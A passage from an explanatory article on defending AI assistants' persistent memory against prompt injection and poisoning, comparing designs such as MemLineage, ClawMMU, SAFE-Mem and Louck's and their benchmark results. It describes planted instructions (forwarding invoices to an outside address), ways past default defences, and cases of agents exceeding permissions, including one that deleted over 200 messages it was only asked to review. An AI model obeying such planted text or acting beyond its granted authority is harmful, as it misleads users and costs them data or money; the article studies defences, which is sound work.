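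Another set of tests used six combinations of a banking task and an attack from AgentDojo, a public benchmark. Only one of the six attacks worked on an ordinary agent, so Ouyang and Hou reran the tests with an agent they had set up to trust instructions in tool results.

| Response to an untrusted value | Attacks that worked, ordinary agent | Tasks completed, ordinary agent | Attacks that worked, trusting agent | Tasks completed, trusting agent |
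|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Refuse | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Remove the text and retry | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Replace the value | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

On AgentDojo, the defence didn't reduce the agent's usefulness and often helped it finish its task. However, the replacement values came from the benchmark's correct answers, which stood in for a trusted source such as a bank's invoice records. An assistant buying a ferry ticket may have no such record. AgentDojo also has no persistent memory, so these tests cover the check before an action but not whether the labels survive between sessions.

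A separate scripted test better shows the drawback of coarse labels. In its 13 cases, trusted and untrusted material appeared in the same context. A system that labelled the whole context as untrusted blocked every action, including the legitimate part. When MemLineage checked each value separately, it completed 9 of the 13 actions and kept out all the attacker's values. This supports finer labels, although Ouyang and Hou wrote the scenarios themselves.

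They also found three ways past MemLineage's default settings. The agent may fail to record an untrusted parent, an attacker may surround the parent with trusted material so that its weight falls below the threshold, or a long chain of summaries may weaken the link, as in the example above. Stricter settings blocked all three, but the one that refuses sensitive actions based on memories with no recorded parent also blocked a harmless email the user had directly asked the agent to remember.

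Louck reached a similar result with a stand-in for MemLineage, which stopped direct attacks but let through 47 per cent of those that disguised their source. In a smaller test on three models, a stricter version blocked attacks that used the agent's own summaries, but also blocked every legitimate action whose source was unclear. It still let through 74 per cent of attacks in which a trusted tool repeated the attacker's text. Louck was comparing these stand-ins with his own design, which ties a memory's authority to its original source, so the exact figures may not apply to MemLineage itself. But the weakness in the default settings is real, since Ouyang and Hou also report it.

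### Withdrawing trust from a source

Records of origin also help after an attack. If the woman learns in the autumn that the agency isn't official, the assistant may already have used the original note to write a summary of her trip and a procedure for booking ferries. Deleting the note would leave both in place.

With ClawMMU, she could revoke the travel page instead. Every source has a counter that starts at 0 and goes up by one each time the owner revokes or corrects the source. Each derived memory includes a copy of the counters of all its sources, including indirect ones. The booking procedure's copy of the travel page's counter would be 0. When the assistant next retrieves the procedure, the software detects that the page's counter is now 1 and no longer relies on the procedure's old label.

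The software checks each copy when the assistant tries to use it, including copies in search indexes and saved checkpoints, so it doesn't have to find them all when she revokes the page. The current counters are stored outside the checkpoints, so restoring an old checkpoint doesn't make the procedure valid again. Hu and colleagues say MemLineage has no comparable way to invalidate everything derived from a bad entry.

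Lin and colleagues address part of the same problem with Zep Agent Skills, a system that links each learned procedure to the records of the runs that support it. If someone deletes one of those records, the system stops offering the procedure until the procedure is repaired. This would suit the woman's booking procedure, which came from a purchase that seemed to succeed.

Revoking a source can destroy a lot of useful memory. Lin and colleagues report a test of LinEra, a system by Ameur and colleagues that counts everything the model could see while writing a memory as one of its sources. Deleting 1 per cent of the messages in ten long conversations made 73.0 per cent of the derived memories unreadable when the model had summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8 per cent when it had summarised four messages at a time.

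The loss also lowered the assistant's score on questions about the conversations, from 27.8 to 13.8 with whole-session summaries but only from 31.8 to 30.7 with the shorter ones. These scores are from before the system had rebuilt any of the lost memories, so some of the damage may be temporary.

The result suggests a way to make labels more precise without estimating influence. If the model sees only four messages when it writes a note, the software can safely list those four as the sources and leave out the rest of the session. But the model may then miss connections between distant parts of a conversation. That didn't seem to matter in this test, since the shorter summaries led to better answers even before the deletions. However, the test covered only ten conversations and one fairly small model.

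Revocation also depends on the woman finding out that the page was wrong. It can't recover money the assistant has already paid, and Hu and colleagues list actions taken before a revocation as an unsolved problem.

### Where correct labels don't help

Even with perfect labels, a false memory can lead to a wrong answer. Suppose the woman asks who sells ferry tickets, the assistant names the agency, and she books with it herself. ClawMMU would allow this, because the assistant has only read and repeated the claim. Hu and colleagues don't promise that memories are correct or that the model will make good decisions. Louck found that false memories still often influenced answers under every defence in his tests, including his own.

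Labels might reduce this problem if the assistant told her that its answer came from a travel website. The system could also rank untrusted memories lower when it searches. According to Lin and colleagues, Karunanidhi found that this can restore accuracy after an attack but can also exclude legitimate information. The ferry timetable, for example, is correct, but it has the same label as the claim about the agency because both came from the same page.

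All these systems also depend on the software labelling each input correctly when it arrives. The "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found put a company's text in the user's input box, where the software would probably label it as hers. The same could happen if she pasted in someone else's recipe. The software may also label a tourism board's database as a trusted source even if agencies write their own entries in it. ClawMMU avoids that error by treating all tool results as Evidence, but this means it can't trust her bank's records either.

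Developers can also set these systems up incorrectly. In ClawMMU, someone has to decide which values a tool may accept from anywhere, and Hu and colleagues consider a wrong decision the main remaining risk. In AgentKernel, every route to the memory store has to go through the system's own checks, because the labels won't protect the store if an agent can open its files directly.

None of these papers shows its system working in a consumer assistant. AgentKernel and ClawMMU are designs, and MemLineage is research software tested on a small scale with real models. Speed is unlikely to be the obstacle, since MemLineage's checks took less than a millisecond. But a vendor would have to label the text from every website, file and connected app, and would probably have to ask users to approve some actions their assistants now take automatically. The papers don't measure how many approval requests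 an ordinary user would get.

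## What counts as the user's permission to remember something?

The simplest way to protect an assistant's memory would be to keep all third-party content out of it. That would block the false claim about the ferry agency, but it would also stop the assistant from saving the date when a user says "remember the deadline in this email". The user is entitled to ask for that, even though someone else wrote the email.

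*SAFE-Mem*, an October 2026 paper on a memory design of the same name, gives an idea of how such a ban would affect the memories users want kept. Without any defence, assistants running on four models gave the right content for 71.5 to 79.5 per cent of the things users had explicitly asked them to remember. With a defence that withheld everything derived from outside content, they did so for only 2 to 10 per cent, because most of what users ask an assistant to remember reaches it alongside such content.

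### Storing, believing and acting

Suppose the woman planning her island trip gets an email from a tour operator saying the balance is due on 14 May. Someone has also planted an instruction in the email for AI assistants to always forward invoices to an outside address. She asks her assistant to remember the deadline.

She has clearly given permission to store the statement that the email gives 14 May as the deadline. She has probably also given permission to treat the date as true, because if she asks in April when the balance is due, she will expect a plain answer. She has not given permission to pay the operator. Her request has nothing to do with invoices, so it does not authorize the planted line.

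One of these permissions doesn't imply another. If the operator mistyped the date, the assistant can do exactly as she asked and still give her a wrong answer. Even if the remembered date is right, a payment would be a mistake if she has decided to cancel the tour.

Lin and colleagues draw a similar line in their survey, first posted in April 2026. A check at the time of writing establishes only that the policy allowed the entry into memory. Before an assistant uses a stored value in an action, they would have the system also check the value's factual basis and whether the assistant has permission to act. Their condition for authorised writing is that every entry m in the memory store satisfies:

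src(m) ≠ ⊥ and auth_W(src(m), m, t_w(m)) = 1

Here src(m) is the principal the entry came from, and ⊥ means the system has no such principal on record. The function auth_W returns 1 if the system has authenticated that principal, tied the principal to this particular write, and found that the system's policy permitted the write at t_w(m), the time it happened. The system has to run this check itself, so an entry doesn't pass merely because it contains the words "approved by the user".

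An empty memory satisfies the condition because it has no entries that could fail. Lin and colleagues therefore also require the assistant to reach a minimum score on tasks that depend on memory. The evaluator sets this minimum before testing, and it must be higher than the assistant's score with memory switched off.

The tour operator wrote the date, and the woman told the assistant to save it to memory. The hardest question is how much authority her instruction gives to the operator's words. The condition doesn't settle this, so whoever writes the policy has to decide.

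### Five kinds of claim

One such policy, from SAFE-Mem, ranks claims by how much of the assistant's behaviour they would control. Its categories are based on the philosopher John Searle's account of what people do when they speak. The table lists the categories from lowest to highest, with examples from the woman's trip.

| Kind | What it controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Nothing; it records what a source said | The email gives 14 May as the deadline |
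| Attribute | Answers about a person or thing | The balance is due on 14 May |
| Preference | Choices made for the user | She prefers morning crossings |
| Rule | Every occasion that meets some condition | Always forward invoices to this address |
| Permission | What the assistant may do, or whom it may trust | The assistant may pay this operator without asking |

Each source has a ceiling, which is the highest kind of claim it can establish. The user's own messages can establish anything up to a permission. Another person in the conversation can establish attributes, but only about himself. Emails, web pages and other documents can establish only descriptions, whatever they contain. If κ(c) is the kind of a claim c and α(c) is its source's ceiling, the claim counts at the level:

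λ(c) = min(κ(c), α(c))

This is the minimum rule applied to what a claim may do, and it limits the user's statements too. If the woman mentions that her sister likes window seats, the claim has the woman's authority but is only a description, so the assistant can't use it as a preference when booking the woman's own seat.

In the deadline email, the date is an attribute and the planted line is a rule, but the email's ceiling limits both to descriptions. A model then reads the woman's message without seeing the email and decides whether she asked the assistant to keep anything and, if so, what kind of thing. She asked it to keep a fact, so the deadline becomes an attribute. The planted line remains a description because her request doesn't refer to it.

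This step is an endorsement, like the owner's approval in ClawMMU. SAFE-Mem records it by linking the deadline to both the email it came from and the request that endorsed it. The email's text can affect which of its claims her request covers, but only her own words determine the highest level of trust those claims can reach.

The ranks take effect when she comes back. SAFE-Mem classifies each new request by the kind of claim needed to answer it. If she asks when the balance is due, the answer requires an attribute, so the software can put the deadline in the prompt. If she asks what to do with her invoices, the answer requires a rule, so the software doesn't consider the planted line. It can still use that line if she asks what the email said. SAFE-Mem also checks tool calls. It refuses any call containing an address that she didn't mention and that appears only in entries ranked too low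 for the purpose.

If the assistant wrongly took her request to cover the planted line as well, it could store the line as an attribute at most, because she asked it to remember a fact. The line still couldn't act as a rule. The cap helps less against false facts. If she asked the assistant to remember the payment details in a fraudulent email, it would store the false bank account number as an attribute with her authority.

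### How well the ranking works

In tests on MPBench, a benchmark by Dash and colleagues, SAFE-Mem cut the attack success rate from 26.7 to 2.6 per cent on GPT-5.6-terra and from 49.8 to 6.2 per cent on GPT-4o-mini. Attacks rewritten to exploit SAFE-Mem's design raised the success rate by at most 1.4 percentage points on the three models tested. The assistants also got better at recalling what users had asked them to keep, with recall rates of 83 to 86 per cent across four models.

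The researchers also paired 249 genuine requests to remember something with attack documents, a setup close to the deadline email case. The request raised its own claim 90 to 94 per cent of the time, but never raised the planted claim in any of the 498 pairings, on any of the three models.

SAFE-Mem stored the planted claim in 38.0 per cent of attacks on GPT-5.6-terra and 57.6 per cent on GPT-4o-mini, but retrieved it for the attacker's intended request in only 1.1 and 2.8 per cent. A user who found the line about invoices in her memory settings might be alarmed, unless the product made clear that the line was only a record of what an email said.

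The scheme still depends on models' judgements. The researchers labelled 100 user sentences by hand, and the model agreed with them on 84 per cent about whether and how the user had asked for something to be kept. (The paper describes only four disagreements, although 84 per cent of 100 leaves 16.) On whether a request needed more than a description, agreement was 94.0 per cent for GPT-5.6-terra and 85.3 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. These error rates matter less here than they would in a filter that reads an attacker's text, because the model reads only the user's words and the sender of an email cannot steer its mistakes.

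Documents also influenced the assistants when nobody was attacking. Some harmless test documents merely suggested something about the user. With SAFE-Mem, the assistant on GPT-5.6-terra avoided stating the suggestion as fact in 48.4 per cent of these cases, compared with 35.1 per cent without it. It still presented unconfirmed claims about users as fact in about half the cases.

### Endorsement without self-approval

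Louck's June 2026 design concentrates on consequential actions, such as payments, changes to settings and sending out data. When the assistant writes a memory entry, the design fixes that entry's authority according to its origin. Entries from the user or a trusted tool can justify an action, while the assistant's own notes can only inform it. Outside content, and anything derived from it, can't justify any action.

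Outside information can still become usable if at least two independent trusted sources confirm it, or if the user authorises the exact action. If the travel page had been right about the ferry agency, and the ferry company's register and the port authority's licensing database had both listed the agency, the assistant could have paid it. Ten more web pages repeating the claim would not count as confirmation, and neither would a sentence on the page saying that the port authority had verified it. The two sources must also belong to separate organisations and draw on different data. If the port authority copied its list from the ferry company, the two would count as one source.

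The user's authorisation is just as narrow. It covers one tool, one recipient and one amount, and it works only once. If the recipient changed after she approved the payment, her authorisation would no longer apply.

Louck switched this route off to measure what it contributes. The attack success rate stayed at zero, but the agents' score on legitimate tasks fell from 96 to 77 per cent because outside information could no longer become usable. He doesn't know how often two independent sources exist for everyday actions. A small tour operator may not appear in any register, and then the woman would have to approve the payment herself.

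### What the machine-checked proof covers

Louck also built a formal model of an assistant's memory and used a program called TLC to examine every state it could reach. The model had three memory slots, allowed up to two sessions, and required two independent sources. He wanted no untrusted entry ever to trigger a consequential action without either those two sources or a fresh authorisation from the user.

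The model checker TLC found that the property fails if the system relies on an entry's wording, or on a record of derivation that paraphrasing can break. In these cases, an untrusted entry comes in, the assistant rewords it, and the reworded entry triggers an action. The property also fails if the system doesn't record an entry's origin when saving it. With Louck's rule in place, the property held in all 3,270 reachable states.

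Three slots are far fewer than any real memory has. To extend the result to larger memories, Louck first had TLC check that every single step from any state of the small model that satisfies the property preserves it. He then argued by hand that the reasoning doesn't depend on the number of slots or sessions. The argument is good, but he doesn't call it a machine-checked proof for memories of any size.

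The result also depends on assumptions about the world outside the model. The software must label every entry with its true origin, using an authenticated channel rather than the entry's text. The attacker must not control the channel through which the user gives approval, and the confirming sources must be independent. In Louck's test with three models, attackers who controlled two independent sources succeeded 67 per cent of the time. A real system would also have to identify which memory supplied a value such as the payee's name, which is hard if the model pieced that value together from several fragments.

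Even if all of this holds, the proof covers only the system's actions. For a payment, it shows that the system asked the user for approval, but not that she was right to give it.

The defence that did so badly on recall in *SAFE-Mem* was a strict version of Louck's design. It withheld untrusted memories from answers as well as from actions, which Louck doesn't require. Louck found no loss of legitimate actions in his own tests, but trusted sources had already confirmed the actions he counted. In the *SAFE-Mem* tests, a looser version that restricted only security-relevant values let 39.4 per cent of attacks through. An attack counted as successful in those tests if the answer endorsed a planted claim, which Louck never promised to prevent.

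### Clicks, ambiguous answers and standing approvals

All these schemes depend on recognising which words come from the user. A pre-filled link undermines that by putting a company's words in the user's input box. SAFE-Mem would give those words the highest ceiling and could treat the line about remembering the company as the user's own request. In Louck's terms, the origin label is wrong, so his guarantee no longer applies.

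The app can fix this before the memory system is involved, since it has the link and can detect that the user didn't type the text. It could treat the text as third-party content and ask her separately before storing anything the text requests. Pressing send can fairly be taken as her approval of the summary, but it's a stretch to treat it as approval of a lasting record that she trusts the company. Pasted text is harder, because people paste in their own notes as well as strangers' recipes, and the app can't distinguish between them.

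What a "yes" permits depends on the question it answers. When Rehberger agreed to hear more about Einstein, Gemini treated his reply as permission to save false facts. SAFE-Mem should resist this, because it checks only the user's words for permission, and a bare "yes" contains no request to remember anything. Attacks that wait for a later reply succeeded 46.2 per cent of the time on GPT-4o-mini without a defence and 6.2 per cent with SAFE-Mem. But a model that is given only the word "yes" may also miss real permission, such as a reply to "Shall I remember this deadline?"

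It would be safer to collect such answers outside the conversation, through a button that applies to one proposed entry, much as Louck ties an approval to a single payment. The button wouldn't help a user if the assistant had talked her into saving a page's recommendation. *SAFE-Mem* concedes that she has then endorsed it, but only for the kind of claim that the request names. That seems right, since a system that second-guessed every clear "yes" would take the decision away from her.

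A standing approval covers text that nobody has written yet. Suppose the woman tells her assistant to always remember deadlines from the tour operator's emails. The rule is in her own words, so she has the authority to make it. But she hasn't seen next month's email, and someone may have broken into the operator's account by then.

On a reasonable reading, her approval covers only dates from that sender, up to the level of an attribute. It shouldn't extend to payments. Under Louck's rule, a payee or amount that comes from an email needs fresh authorisation each time, unless two trusted sources confirm it. Lin and colleagues describe another system, PerMIT, that similarly ties confirmations to an exact value and a particular tool. Repeated authorisation is tedious for someone who pays the same supplier every week, but she could avoid it by typing the account details herself.

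Standing approvals can also end. Lin and colleagues' condition tests a write against the policy in force when it happened, so a deadline saved in March remains properly authorised after the woman withdraws her approval in April. The system has to check separately, when it uses the entry, whether the assistant should still rely on it.

### When the employer and the user disagree

A workplace assistant has at least two principals, the employee who uses it and the employer who provides it, and they can disagree about what it should remember. A saleswoman might ask the assistant to remember a client's mobile number when company policy is to keep client details only in the customer database. Or the employer might want the assistant to note that she often hands in reports late, and she might object.

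SAFE-Mem limits the scope of a principal's authority to that principal. The researchers tested this limit on an agent that answers questions about patient records and shares one memory among its users. The attacker was one of those users, so the planted entries carried a real principal's authority. The agent drafted code for the wrong patient on 72.4 per cent of the victim's questions, but the tool check blocked all of it from running. Without the scope limit, 44.4 per cent of the attacks succeeded.

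Scope works well between equals, because one customer has no authority to set rules for another. An employer has some authority over an employee's assistant, but scope alone doesn't determine how much.

Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, addresses the related problem of who may see a memory, rather than who may write one. In Liu's design, each entry carries a list of the people who were present when the assistant recorded it. Only people on every source's list can see an entry that combines several sources. Giving more people access to an entry requires an explicit decision about that entry, and the decision doesn't carry over to later summaries. If the system can't establish who was present, it doesn't store the entry. In a test on 10,000 simulated histories, the design never placed a forbidden entry in a prompt, whereas ordinary retrieval did so in 82 per cent of prompts.

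Permission to write could work similarly. The assistant would store an entry only if every principal with a stake in it agreed, and a summary that mixed company and personal material would keep the restrictions of both. The employer could then keep client numbers out of memory, and the saleswoman could keep out remarks about her lateness. But giving everyone a veto goes too far if the company has good reason to keep a record she dislikes. Liu's design avoids this problem by assuming a single owner who may see everything, but in a workplace the employer and employee may disagree about who the owner is.

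A more workable division would separate storing, believing and acting. The employer would decide which company information the assistant may store and what it may do with company money, while the employee would decide what it records as her preferences. Neither could write in the other's name, so any note about late reports would appear as the employer's statement, not as an established fact about her. They could still disagree about whether an entry should exist, so someone has to set the order of priority, and the employee should be able to see it. Employers may also lack the controls to do their part, as Copilot's administrators did during its preview.

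Permissions at work also change. Lin and colleagues give the example of a project assistant that has stored a restricted configuration for a collaborator who then loses access. The assistant should leave the configuration out of its next handover note. If the collaborator later regains access, the assistant may wrongly keep refusing to share the configuration because it remembers the earlier refusal.

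### Permissions that nobody planted

An assistant's memory can end up with the wrong permissions even without an attacker, as Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol found in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026). They mention an email agent whose owner had told it to confirm before acting. The agent lost that instruction when the software compacted its context, and it then deleted more than 200 messages it had only been asked to review.

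A benchmark built to study such errors has one model, the writer, keep a record of an organisation's permissions as they change. Another model, the executor, later receives a request and can consult only that record. A hidden ledger determines whether the request is authorised. In one case, an approver lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a supplier for up to $6,000, then narrows this to lunches. A purchasing record from someone with no approval power lists the supplier under lunches and reception refreshments. The writer adds refreshments to the stored permission, and the executor places a $6,000 order for them.

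The tests covered purchasing, cybersecurity and finance, with seven writers and two executors. When the writer updated a structured record bit by bit, the record wrongly authorised up to 45.4 per cent of the unauthorised requests, with the highest rate in finance. Executors then carried out the request in 99.0 per cent of trials. After Cerruti and colleagues replaced the faulty record with a correct one, executors carried out the request in 1 of 390 trials. The executors' actions were reasonable given the records they received.

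The researchers also tested whether an agent's own activity could become a source of authority. After each request, they logged the executor's decision in the history and had the writer update its memory before the next request. They repeated this for three rounds. A control group started from the same memories and received the same number of updates, but these contained neutral notices.

With the real log lines, the writers created 171 permission records that cited only those lines, compared with 4 in the control group. Three language models reviewed the errors that entered this way and classed nearly all of them as cases where the writer had treated an order, a refusal or a referral to someone else as permission.

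Despite these counts, the rate of unauthorised actions rose by less than three percentage points, perhaps because many of the invented permissions didn't match any later request. But by the third round, the share of authorised requests that agents carried out was 14.3 percentage points lower than in the control group. The drop was largest in cybersecurity, where the final memories held an average of 4.4 genuine permissions, compared with 5.8 in the control group. Finance was unaffected, and writing the log back only once made no difference. Cerruti and colleagues haven't identified which log lines caused the losses.

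Under Louck's rule, a permission that rested only on the assistant's own log couldn't justify an action, because the assistant's notes can only provide information. Cerruti and colleagues tested a similar rule on their ordinary histories, without the added log lines. Their filter kept a permission only if every source it cited had the power to grant one. Unauthorised actions fell from 23.5 to 7.3 per cent, but legitimate actions also fell, from 93.1 to 53.2 per cent, partly because the filter deleted valid permissions that also cited a colleague. The filter failed to catch records that named the right approver but got the scope wrong or left out a later withdrawal.

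Rebuilding the memory from the full history after every three blocks of messages cut unauthorised actions from 27.7 to 4.3 per cent on average across the three fields, while legitimate actions rose from 94.5 to 96.0 per cent. But the writer had to read up to three times as much text. In a small purchasing test, the rate of unauthorised actions was 2.5 per cent when the rebuild came after the last misleading message, but 48.1 per cent when two ordinary updates followed it.
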